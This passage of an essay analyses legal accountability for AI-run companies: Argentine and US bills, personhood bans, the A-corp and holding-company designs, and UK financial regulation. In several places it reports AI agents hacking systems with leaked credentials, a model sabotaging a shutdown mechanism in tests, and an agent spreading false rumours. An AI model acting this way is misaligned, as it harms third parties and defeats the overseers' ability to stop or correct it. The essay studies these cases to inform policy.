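The definition is also hard to reconcile with article 102, which requires directors to configure and supervise any AI they use. If supervision is part of ordinary operation, every law-abiding company needs a human to operate, so none counts as automated. A court could avoid this result by treating supervision as governance rather than operation, but the text doesn't make that distinction.

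The rival bill has much broader wording, covering companies that algorithms run "wholly or partly", but it excludes any company that needs human employees for everyday tasks. A company could therefore avoid this bill too by hiring a packer. The bill may also cover too many companies. If a translator owns her company, does all the work and lets software send the invoices, the bill may apply because she has no employees and algorithms run part of her business.

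The table applies these definitions and two possible alternatives to both companies.

| Test | Charger company with an AI agent and a part-time packer | Translator's company with invoicing software |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no employees or human resources (government bill) | Probably not automated | Not automated |
| Wholly or partly run by algorithms, needs no employees (rival bill) | Probably not automated | Arguably automated |
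| Software makes most of the decisions | Automated | Depends on what counts as a decision |
| Software can commit the company without human approval | Automated | Automated if invoices go out unchecked |

The share of decisions that software makes is an imprecise measure because it depends on how decisions are counted. Suppose a company's software places 10,000 orders a year at $5 each, and a human signs one lease for $90,000. The software makes 99.99% of the decisions by number but about 36% by value ($50,000 of $140,000). A founder could also change the count by splitting or combining orders.

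A test based on human approval addresses the problem more directly, because it depends on whether software can bind the company before any person has agreed. It can still lead to rubber-stamping, since someone who approves 2,400 orders in an eight-hour day has 12 seconds for each. Limiting the test to significant transactions would give founders a reason to split large ones. But every approval would leave the name of a person whom a court could question, and a founder couldn't avoid the test by hiring a packer who approves nothing.

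The Senate could also leave out a definition. Article 102 already applies whenever directors use AI, however many people the company employs. If Bullrich's requirement went there instead of into article 14, hiring a packer would not affect whether it applied. The requirement would also cover ordinary companies, so it would have to be stricter the more the software can do on its own. The translator might only have to check her invoices, while the charger company would need someone able to stop its agent.

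## US laws that keep responsibility with people

Delaware's draft and Argentina's bill each create a category of automated company and set how many humans it needs. Other American legislators have worked within the existing categories. Some have tried to stop the law from treating software as a person or letting it hold a company post, and others have tried to stop people from avoiding responsibility by saying the software acted on its own. A founder can't avoid either kind of law by hiring a part-time packer, because both also apply to ordinary companies.

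### Bans on AI personhood

Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022. Its statute says that AI, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", according to Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

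These laws barely affect an automated company, because the legal person in Bayern's scheme is the LLC, not the program. Idaho's statute also preserves the status of corporations and other business entities that the state already recognized. The bans do prevent courts from holding software liable for harm instead of the people behind it. Courts were already unlikely to do so, because current law treats AI as property that nobody can sue, as Mukherjee and Chang point out in *Operational Agency* (2026).

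Much of the criticism concerns AI minds rather than companies. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts related bills in twelve states since 2022 and argues that legislators can't settle a scientific and philosophical question by declaring that AI isn't conscious. A legislature that only wants human accountability can leave consciousness out of its law, as Idaho's did.

### Ohio's ban on AI officers

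The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which State Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, goes further. Under the bill, no AI system could "serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company or partnership, and any attempt to appoint one would be void. AI systems also couldn't own property. Claggett wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States' *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*.

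Ohio's *House Bill 469* was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page on the bill, and it lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year. A Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, contains the same ban on AI officers.

The ban probably wouldn't cover the phone-charger company if a human officer approved all of its AI agent's proposals without reading them. Nobody would have appointed the agent to a post, so a court would have no appointment to declare void. A customer could argue that the agent "serves as" a manager in practice, but a court that agreed would have to decide how many proposals an officer must reject before the software stops being the manager. The bill contains no test for that and no penalty for breaking the ban.

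The company's contracts would probably be valid too. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software bind a company to a deal that no human reviewed, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

Two other sections of the bill matter more to the officer. One makes the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI system responsible for any harm it causes. The other requires owners to supervise any system that could reasonably affect people's welfare, property or safety. The bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, deploys, operates or "otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system, so the officer might be an owner without holding any shares. A founder who launched a program and then resigned from her LLC would probably still be an owner, since she created or deployed the program. If someone could find her, this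 would close more of the gap in Bayern's scheme than the ban on AI officers does.

However, a corporation can also be an owner. If a court decided that the charger company was its agent's only owner, the company would have the duty to supervise, even though no one there does any supervising.

The bill also leaves unclear whether an owner who did nothing wrong would have to pay. The section on harm doesn't mention fault, which suggests strict liability. But the next section provides that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would be almost pointless if owners were liable without fault. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, notes that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning unanticipated behaviour, but never uses the term. A provision using it could have settled whether an owner can avoid liability because the AI's behaviour was unanticipated.

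The bill is gentler on the investors behind a thinly funded company. A claimant can hold a parent company or "key stakeholder" liable only by proving one of these things:

- Somebody intentionally left the company short of capital to avoid paying damages.
- The corporate structure served to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability.
- The stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to hide behind layers of companies.

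All three depend largely on what somebody was trying to do, which is again hard to prove. A founder who put in $10,000 because it was all she had would probably avoid liability, whereas Delaware's draft would at least compare the company's capital with a fixed minimum.

Ohio's ban has no exception for companies formed elsewhere. A Delaware AIC must have an AI agent as its manager. If one did business in Ohio, an Ohio court would have to choose between declaring the manager's appointment void and applying the internal affairs doctrine, under which Delaware law governs who can manage the company.

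### California's bar on blaming the software

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has been in force since 1 January 2026. When someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused them, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

The defendant can still contest the claim on other grounds. An opinion piece in Common Dreams lists three that the statute expressly preserves:

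- **Causation:** something other than the defendant's conduct or its AI system caused the harm.
- **Foreseeability:** a reasonable person in the defendant's position wouldn't have expected harm of this kind.
- **Comparative fault:** somebody else, perhaps the claimant, was partly to blame and should bear part of the loss.

The excuse that California abolished was already weak. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website's chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told the customer. Dickinson Wright notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, likewise treats a program as an instrument of the person using it.

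AB 316 bars a company from pleading that its agent acted alone, but the company can recover much of that defence by using the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This argument gets weaker as incidents accumulate. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about its agents' behaviour, which included using exposed credentials and injecting commands into databases. A company that now gives an agent unrestricted internet access will struggle to convince a jury that a break-in was unforeseeable.

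AB 316 doesn't require a company to have any people, or enough money to pay damages. It also covers only civil claims, so it doesn't help a prosecutor.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI may show how far courts still accept the excuse. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is suing under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting that suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman. These defendants are easy to find and can afford to pay, so even clear rulings wouldn't settle what to do about a company with no money and no known human behind it.

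### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally requires proof that the accused intentionally or knowingly accessed a computer without authorization. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that such requirements, written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws against rogue AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

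The next day Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would fall under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either from committing or attempting a hacking offence.

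The phrase "recklessly causes" doesn't specify whose recklessness counts. A criminal court doesn't recognize a state of mind in software, although Delaware's draft would presume one. Hawley was clearer in *The Washington Post*, where he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. In criminal law, recklessness usually requires a person to be aware of a serious risk and disregard it, so carelessness isn't enough.

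The test for developers is easier to meet. Hawley's article proposed charging companies that know their agents are capable of crime, and the announced version adds companies that only had reason to know. A developer that tests its models' hacking skills, as OpenAI does, will find it hard to deny that it knew or had reason to know, so a court case would mostly be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

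Prison terms under the CFAA range from one to twenty years, according to Common Dreams. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Because a company can't serve a sentence, his threat depends on prosecutors proving that a particular executive had the required state of mind. This might be feasible if an executive signed off on the safety tests, but it would be much harder if the company's only officer approves whatever appears on his screen.

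RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the proposal to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison is fair when a criminal tells an agent to hack somebody, but much weaker when nobody gave such an order, because the agent, unlike the car, initiated the crime. Participants in an October panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus raised a better objection. They warned against automatically attributing criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). The safeguards test partly answers this objection, because a developer that took reasonable precautions would not be liable.

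The bill covers only hacking. It would not apply to a company whose agent sent out false invoices, as one did in Bottleneck Labs' trial, or to a company that sold faulty chargers. It also seems unlikely to pass soon. RedState doubted that any such proposal would advance so late in this Congress, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

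### One break-in under three laws

Suppose the charger company gets an order for 5,000 chargers, due Friday, but its supplier has reserved the stock for another customer. The company's AI agent finds a password that one of the supplier's employees left in a public file. It logs in, reassigns the stock to the company and corrupts the order database, which costs the supplier $80,000. The company has assets of $10,000. Its officer had approved a proposal that read "secure 5,000 units from supplier by Friday".

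The table shows when each party might be liable. The California column assumes an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

| Possible defendant | Ohio's bill | California, with AB 316 | Hawley–Murphy bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger company | Yes, as owner or user | If it took too little care | If it was reckless in running the agent |
| Its officer | If he counts as an owner or user | If he was careless himself | If he disregarded a risk he knew about |
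| Founder who launched the agent and left | Probably, as an owner | If she was careless in launching it | Only if she still counts as its operator and was reckless |
| Developer of the model | If a defect or its negligence caused the loss | If a defect or its negligence caused the loss | If it had reason to know the agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards |

The company is the easiest party to sue. In Ohio the supplier might have to prove little more than that the company's agent did the damage. In California it would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions and that this caused the loss. The company could reply that the supplier had made its own password public. If a jury put a quarter of the blame on the supplier, the damages would fall to $60,000. Either way, the supplier would struggle to collect more than $10,000.

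Prosecuting the officer under existing law would probably fail because he intended to buy chargers, not to break into a computer. The supplier could sue under the CFAA if it lost at least $5,000, but the officer's lack of intent would be a problem there too.

Mukherjee and Chang give a similar example. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The request is too general to show that the user meant to copy anything or knew that copying would happen. To hold the user liable for the agents' acts, a court would also need to find that the user had the practical ability to supervise them, which the user may lack. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts treat features of the software, such as its safety measures, as evidence of fault in the people who built or used it.

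If the proposal had mentioned the password, the officer's approval would be strong evidence that he knew about the break-in. An officer who wants to stay out of prison therefore has a reason to prefer short proposals and to avoid the agent's logs. Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids the truth as if he knew it, but a prosecutor would have to show that the officer suspected something.

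The Hawley–Murphy bill would reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose the agent had tried to guess three other suppliers' passwords the week before, and the officer had ignored an alert about it. A prosecutor would have a good case that he was reckless. Without the alert, she could point only to the publicity about rogue agents, which is better evidence that he should have known of the risk than that he actually knew of it. An officer who never set up any alerts might therefore be safer than one who set them up and missed one. A law that required alerts and punished their absence would avoid rewarding officers for not setting them up.

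The developer is probably the defendant best able to pay $80,000, but causation is harder to prove against it. One firm may have trained the model and another packaged it as an agent. The charger company then gave it internet access, and the officer approved the order. Each can argue that somebody else's decision mattered more. Ohio's bill would protect the developer from liability for a user's "mere misuse" unless the claimant proved negligence or a design defect. The Congressional Internet Caucus panel thought liability might be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model.

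Ohm's proposals would help the supplier somewhat. He suggested amending the CFAA so that victims could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also proposed strict liability, but only for serious physical injury or death, which wouldn't cover a corrupted database.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

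AI providers can try to pass these losses on to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake.

Those terms don't stop the supplier from suing the provider, because the supplier never agreed to them, and no contract can transfer criminal guilt. But they would make it hard for the charger company to recover its own losses from the provider. If the terms also required customers to reimburse the provider for claims by outsiders, the provider could pay the supplier $80,000 and then demand that amount from the charger company. The provider would recover little from a company with $10,000, but a large retailer that ran the same agent could have to repay the full amount.

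Terms that shift losses to the customer can be reasonable, because the customer decides which accounts and systems the agent can use, and the provider can't watch every deployment. But the customer can't inspect the model's training or correct a tendency to treat hacking as a shortcut. When OpenAI's own agents, not a customer's, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI blamed "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A provider that can shift the whole loss to its customers has less reason to fix such a tendency.

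Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed almost the opposite arrangement in their AI LEAD Act of 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that the bill would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. A business that deployed an AI system could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* also includes provisions on unconscionable limits on liability that could restrict terms like the provider's.

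Under that bill, the supplier would have a clearer claim against a developer with money, if it could prove a defect. The claim wouldn't depend on finding a human at the charger company. But the officer would have even less reason to read what he approves, because the bill would put most of the liability on the developer.

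## Scholars' designs for companies owned by people and run by AI

US lawmakers have mostly tried to find a responsible person after an AI agent has done harm. Several scholars would identify that person before the agent starts work, by designing companies that people own and AI runs. They disagree about how much the person must be able to do. Another view is that the law should rely less on individuals and hold the company itself accountable.

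### The A-corp and the problem of telling agents apart

*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib on the Institute for Law and AI's website, proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp. This would be a legal person with human owners and AI managers. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court.

They begin with a story set in 2030. A woman lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents from other developers. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody recognizes the agent named in the logs, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

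Her case raises two problems. One is tying an AI's action to a human, which the authors call "thin identity". This is hard partly because people who build or use agents may avoid liability if nobody can trace the agents to them.

"Thick identity" means telling one AI agent from another, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues want this for cases where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. Counting programs is not a reliable way to tell agents apart, because two copies of one model may have conflicting instructions and agents from rival developers may share a goal.

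They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty continues. Deterring them through the law therefore requires knowing whether they have one set of goals or two.

### How ownership ties an action to a person

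The A-corp deals with thin identity through a chain of digital signatures:

1. A person forms the A-corp and discloses that she owns it. If she sells it, the sale takes effect only when it is on the public record.
2. She gives an AI manager a private key, which is a secret code that produces signatures others can check but not forge.
3. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One token might let an agent spend up to $100, and another might only let it read files.
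4. An agent making a deal presents its credentials, and the other party checks them against a registry.
5. If something goes wrong, an investigator follows the signatures back to the key, the A-corp and its owner.

Suppose the phone-charger company is an A-corp, and an agent with a $100 limit orders 5,000 chargers. The supplier's system would reject the order. If the agent had a large enough limit, the order would bind the company, which couldn't argue later that the agent had gone beyond its job.

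The article isn't quite consistent about who could see the owner's name. It describes ownership as public, but it also compares the credentials to a credit card, where the bank doesn't reveal the holder's identity to a shop unless the law compels it. A court could find the owner under either version.

The chain works only if the agent presents its credentials, and an agent that logs into a supplier's computer with a stolen password has no reason to. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use won't be enough, because accident victims never get to check credentials and some businesses prefer not to ask. They would eventually require agents that act in public to work through A-corps, so that the agents can be traced, and would require businesses to check credentials. A business that didn't check might share liability for the harm. These rules could cut off companies like Bayern's pair of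 LLCs from legitimate trade, because those companies have no human owner to register. LoPucki, by contrast, wanted to ban companies run by algorithms.

### What the owner must know and what she can lose

The owner of an A-corp must be identifiable, but she doesn't have to understand the software, read its logs or approve its decisions. The retired neighbour who signs forms for the charger company could also be its nominal owner. The design doesn't require the owner to keep the power to cancel the AI manager's key either, although she could presumably close the company.

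The owner has limited liability, so she normally loses only what she put in. A court may disregard the company's separate legal status and hold her liable for its debts, for instance because she underfunded it. She would also be liable if she ordered the wrongdoing or was negligent in creating the system that caused it.

That gives her some reason to pay attention, but it may also reward her for giving up control. Under the article's proposal, owners are responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. An owner who can't stop her agent has a better argument that she couldn't have prevented a particular fire. The victim would reply that handing over control was careless. A rule that every owner must be able to cancel the key would avoid this dispute.

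Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability by arguing that punishing people for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nothing. They also hope that limited liability will attract people to the A-corp before the law requires one, a reason that would no longer apply once A-corps became compulsory. Arbel and colleagues would consider making owners liable without limit if this proved necessary in practice.

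### Whether an AI manager would protect the company's money

For thick identity, the article relies on the agents' need for resources. Any agent needs computing power, whatever its goal, and the A-corp's money pays for it. The agent with the key therefore has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to audit the rest. A-corps that choose badly will waste their money and close. According to the article, each survivor will behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so a court could penalize the right agent by taking the company's assets, without knowing how many programs were inside.

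This argument requires the AI agent to respond to the prospect of losing money, but not to be conscious or to fear punishment. An accompanying online simulation lets visitors watch language models react to changing legal penalties. The simulation is weak evidence about how an agent would run a real business for a year. In Anthropic's shop, an AI "CEO" approved far more requests for leniency than it refused, which suggests that AI managers may make poor auditors. Competition might eventually remove such managers, but each failed company could leave victims unpaid.

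The penalty is also limited by what the company has. Let *p* be the chance of a fire, *A* the company's assets and *V* the value, to the agent's goals, of staying in business. If a fire would bankrupt the company, a rational agent would spend up to

*p* × (*A* + *V*)

on preventing it. With a 1% risk, $10,000 in assets and no future, that is $100. To justify the $10,000 precaution, *A* and *V* together would have to reach $1 million. A profitable A-corp with good prospects might therefore be careful, while one that planned to close next month would not.

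Human ownership makes this harder because the owner can take out the profits, leaving the agent with little to protect. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that she could withdraw everything and close the company. They suggest that she might instead let a successful agent spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. An owner who only wants to sell chargers may see little reason to do this.

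Kolt (2026), a legal scholar who applies the economics of delegation to AI agents, warns more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that work at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. The A-corp's signatures would show which agent placed an order, but not why it did so.

### A human-controlled parent with a veto

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, gives humans more power. He proposes two companies. An AI system runs the operating company from day to day, and a holding company, controlled by a human with legal duties to it, sits above. The holding company keeps these powers and responsibilities:

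- It owns the operating company and is its director.
- It can veto the AI's decisions and shut it down.
- It bears "ultimate legal liability".

The operating company's articles of association would fix its purposes. It couldn't work on weapons or violate human rights, and it would have to publish quarterly reports and undergo an annual outside audit. Certain events, such as a crime or a serious security breach, would suspend the AI immediately and put the holding company in charge.

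The articles would also keep half of the profits in the operating company and direct the other half to research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible legal recognition of AI. An owner therefore couldn't drain the company through dividends, as she could with an A-corp. But it is unclear why ordinary investors would fund a business that never pays them.

The promise of ultimate liability is limited because a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts. To answer the objection that his structure shields people, Brensing relies on courts' existing power to disregard a company that someone uses to evade the law. If the operating company has $10,000, the holding company has $50,000, and the warehouse burns down, the warehouse's owner would normally collect $10,000. If the holding company had guaranteed the operating company's debts, she could collect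 $60,000, or 6% of her loss. The human in control would pay nothing unless he was personally at fault.

The power to shut the AI down is more valuable, provided that the AI can't block it. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, though newer models may behave differently. A shutdown may also come too late, since an agent can do serious damage before anyone at the holding company notices.

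Brensing also wants to discourage humans from using the switch arbitrarily. He doesn't claim that AI is conscious, but he thinks the law should allow for the possibility, and he describes the structure as a basis for cooperation rather than control. Under his plan, an unexplained shutdown could damage the holding company's reputation and expose it to legal claims, which might make its director hesitate in an emergency. Protecting anyone who shuts the AI down in good faith, and asking for reasons afterwards, would reduce the problem.

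He is preparing a pilot in Cyprus, which allows one company to be another's director. Britain wouldn't allow the operating company to have only a corporate director. The arrangement resembles Delaware's draft, where a company is the sole member of each AIC, but the draft doesn't require a human to control that member.

### Rhee's test of duty and accountability

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee 2026), Robert Rhee asks whether an AI should be a manager at all. His principle is that nobody should operate a firm without being subject to duty and accountability, and neither should any autonomous thing to which the law can't apply them. He calls an AI manager that can't meet a manager's basic legal duties a "nonstarter".

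*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee 2025) argues that the law could make a sufficiently advanced AI a legal person, able to serve as a director or partner, but that this would be desirable only if AI created more value as a manager than as a tool. The later work adds safeguards: owners would set the AI's duties by contract, approve certain decisions, monitor the AI and keep the power to remove it. Their potential liability to outsiders would give them a reason to monitor it.

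The A-corp probably fails this test. Its AI manager has no legal existence apart from the company, so it can't sign a contract promising loyalty or be sued for breaking one. Taking the company's assets does little for an owner whose manager has cheated her, because the assets are hers. Arbel and colleagues could reply that taking them holds the manager to account in practice, and it might deter the manager from harming outsiders.

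The charger company's agent might keep buying overpriced stock from a supplier whose own agent runs on the same model. A court could order a disloyal human director to repay his gains, but the agent has gained nothing it could repay, so the owner's main remedy is to remove it. If she replaces it with another copy of the same model, the problem may continue. Brensing's structure is better in theory because the operating company's director is a company controlled by a human. It would meet the spirit of Rhee's principle only if that human really supervised the AI.

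History gives Rhee some support. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders. The law could find, question, prosecute and replace these officeholders. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) similarly points out that when a river becomes a legal person, the "person" is really an organization of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. There is therefore little experience of companies without human officeholders, though this doesn't prove that such a company can't work.

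Rajagopalan would borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and trucks. Her system has six parts: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout an agent's life, and suspension. The A-corp is strong on the parts that concern identity but weaker on financial responsibility, because it sets no minimum capital and doesn't require insurance.

### Sorting agents like dogs and wolves

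Not every agent needs the same safeguards. Wolves are one of four categories of agent in the Harvard framework of Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain. The table combines examples and treatments from Harvard Magazine and Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

| | Has an accountable owner | Has no accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot. The owner pays for its mistakes. | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. The law largely tolerates it. |
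| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system. The law regulates it closely through its owner. | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Regulation keeps it away from anything dangerous. |

Weinstock told Harvard Gazette that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so the charger company's agent would become more like a pit bull when it got a bank account. Because almost every automated company needs a bank account, the framework points towards requiring an owner for nearly all of them.

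The team calls an agent that answers to someone "domesticated". The term covers both control and accountability, though one can exist without the other. Harvard Magazine treats the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI had lost control of them, but everyone could find out whose they were. They seem more like a pit bull that has slipped its lead, because their victims, unlike a wolf's, know whom to sue.

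An agent can lose its owner in several ways. Weinstock imagines thousands of layers of agents giving each other work, until nobody can connect an action to a person. He also worries about "stray dogs", agents that somebody set up for a task and forgot. His immediate answer is to restrict what they can do. A bank's website could refuse any agent without one of his digital "dog tags", and a shop could let agents browse but not buy.

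His longer-term idea of treating ownerless agents like corporations would nearly recreate Bayern's company with no human owner. Rajagopalan objects that personhood alone would provide "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". A victim could sue the agent but would have nobody to question, nothing to collect and no way to stop the agent.

Courts already have a way to deal with property whose owner is missing. Alexander and colleagues describe cases "against" objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which a court decides who gets the goods without treating the goods as responsible for anything. A court might use the same method to take an ownerless agent's money. Fagan would instead reassign the agent itself to a new owner. Both approaches require somebody to gain control of the money or the software first, and neither identifies who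 launched the agent.

### Holding the company alone to account

In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a European Corporate Governance Institute working paper, Petrin (2026) expects the law to move away from individual fault. In Britain and Canada, apart from strict liability, a company is liable only if a court can attribute some human's wrong to it, so a claim against the company fails if an AI system causes harm and no human did anything wrong.

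Petrin would ask whether the company as a whole took reasonable care. Suppose one of the charger company's agents receives reports of overheating batteries, and another, which never sees them, ships 2,000 more chargers. No human knows about either. A court looking for a careless person might find nobody, but under Petrin's approach it could ask why the company had no system for getting safety reports to whoever ships the goods. Some US courts have done something similar by adding together what different employees knew.

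Petrin doesn't think managers can hand over their judgement to AI today. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia accepted that directors could use AI to help them understand board papers, but said technology "cannot displace judgment". A US case, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), was more permissive. The court let a discrimination claim proceed against the maker of a hiring tool, but in his reading it didn't object to AI making the hiring decisions.

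He expects that as AI improves, it will become questionable whether a human should make the final decision at all. Managers would look after the company's systems and controls, and their liability would depend much less on their part in individual decisions.

Petrin also doubts that AI needs legal personhood. He thinks harm that can't be traced to a company's design, testing or supervision will be rare, and that courts can already reach assets controlled by AI. His argument is persuasive for the companies in his cases, which include Air Canada, Tesla and Google, but much less so for a company with $10,000. A court could easily find that company at fault, and the warehouse's owner could still recover only 1% of the damages. Petrin concedes that there may be a gap for offences that require intent or knowledge.

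### What each side would need to show

Those who would penalize only the company need evidence that corporate penalties deter harm even when no manager faces personal consequences. Fines on large firms can't provide that evidence, because those firms also have managers who can lose their jobs. A better test would compare automated companies with and without a personally liable manager, all with enough capital or insurance to pay for the harm they cause. If both groups caused about the same amount of harm, the manager's liability would add little deterrence, although victims might still want somebody to explain what happened.

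Brensing and Rhee need to show that human supervisors change what the AI does. The Cyprus pilot could help if it recorded every veto, how long the supervisor took to act, and the harmful decisions he missed. A year without a veto could mean that the AI behaved well or that the supervisor wasn't looking. Planting a few bad decisions for him to catch would help show which. Rhee's idea of contractual duties also needs a remedy that works better than replacing one copy of a model with another.

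The A-corp's success depends on whether AI managers spend more on safety when their company has more to lose, even when they are unlikely to get caught. Researchers could test this by having the same model run several simulated companies with different assets and chances of detection. The Harvard team's proposal depends more on banks and shops, which would have to turn away paying customers whose agents lack tags and detect agents that use somebody else's.

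## Named executives and automated trading in finance

Brensing's pilot in Cyprus may show whether a human can usefully supervise an AI that runs a company. Banks and stockbrokers have long used software that works too fast for anyone to check each step, and financial regulators still hold people responsible for it. British regulators approve individual executives and hold each to defined duties. The US rule on automated share trading requires brokers to build limits into their systems beforehand and chief executives to certify every year that the controls comply.

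### The UK's Senior Managers regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect in March 2016. The UK government (2015) called the system that the regime replaced "discredited" when it proposed extending the regime to every kind of financial firm. Two regulators enforce the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

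A regulator must approve each person before they take a senior post covered by the regime. It would be unlikely to approve the retired neighbour who signs forms for the phone-charger company to run a bank's IT. For each appointment, the firm must also submit a statement of the manager's responsibilities. Once in the post, the manager has a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in their part of the business.

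The duty doesn't make managers liable for everything that goes wrong. Suppose a bank's fraud software freezes 10,000 innocent customers' accounts overnight. The manager responsible for it could defend herself by showing that her team had tested the software, capped the number of accounts it could freeze in an hour, and kept somebody on call who could switch it off. If she had done none of this, having been asleep when the software acted would be a weak defense.

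"Reasonable steps" is a vague standard. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* found that many senior managers were unsure what it meant for their own business and wanted the regulator to tell them. The vagueness lets the duty cover technology that nobody had in mind in 2016, but managers have to guess how much checking an AI agent needs.

### What TSB's chief information officer failed to check

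In 2015 TSB, a British bank that later had about 5.2 million customers, decided to move its computer systems to a new version of the platform used by its Spanish parent, Sabadell. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new version. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), he was responsible for TSB's IT, the design and management of the move, and the bank's relationship with SABIS.

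Some services went live early and had problems, but Abarca didn't make TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could cope. Eight weeks before the main move, SABIS's system for managing its own suppliers was still incomplete, according to a passage of the notice quoted by The Stack. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready. But it hadn't finished all the tests, and it was relying on other suppliers' assurances, which came with caveats and were partly statements of intent. Abarca attested that he was satisfied with SABIS's letter, but the board's papers didn't include it.

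TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB didn't fully resolve it until December.

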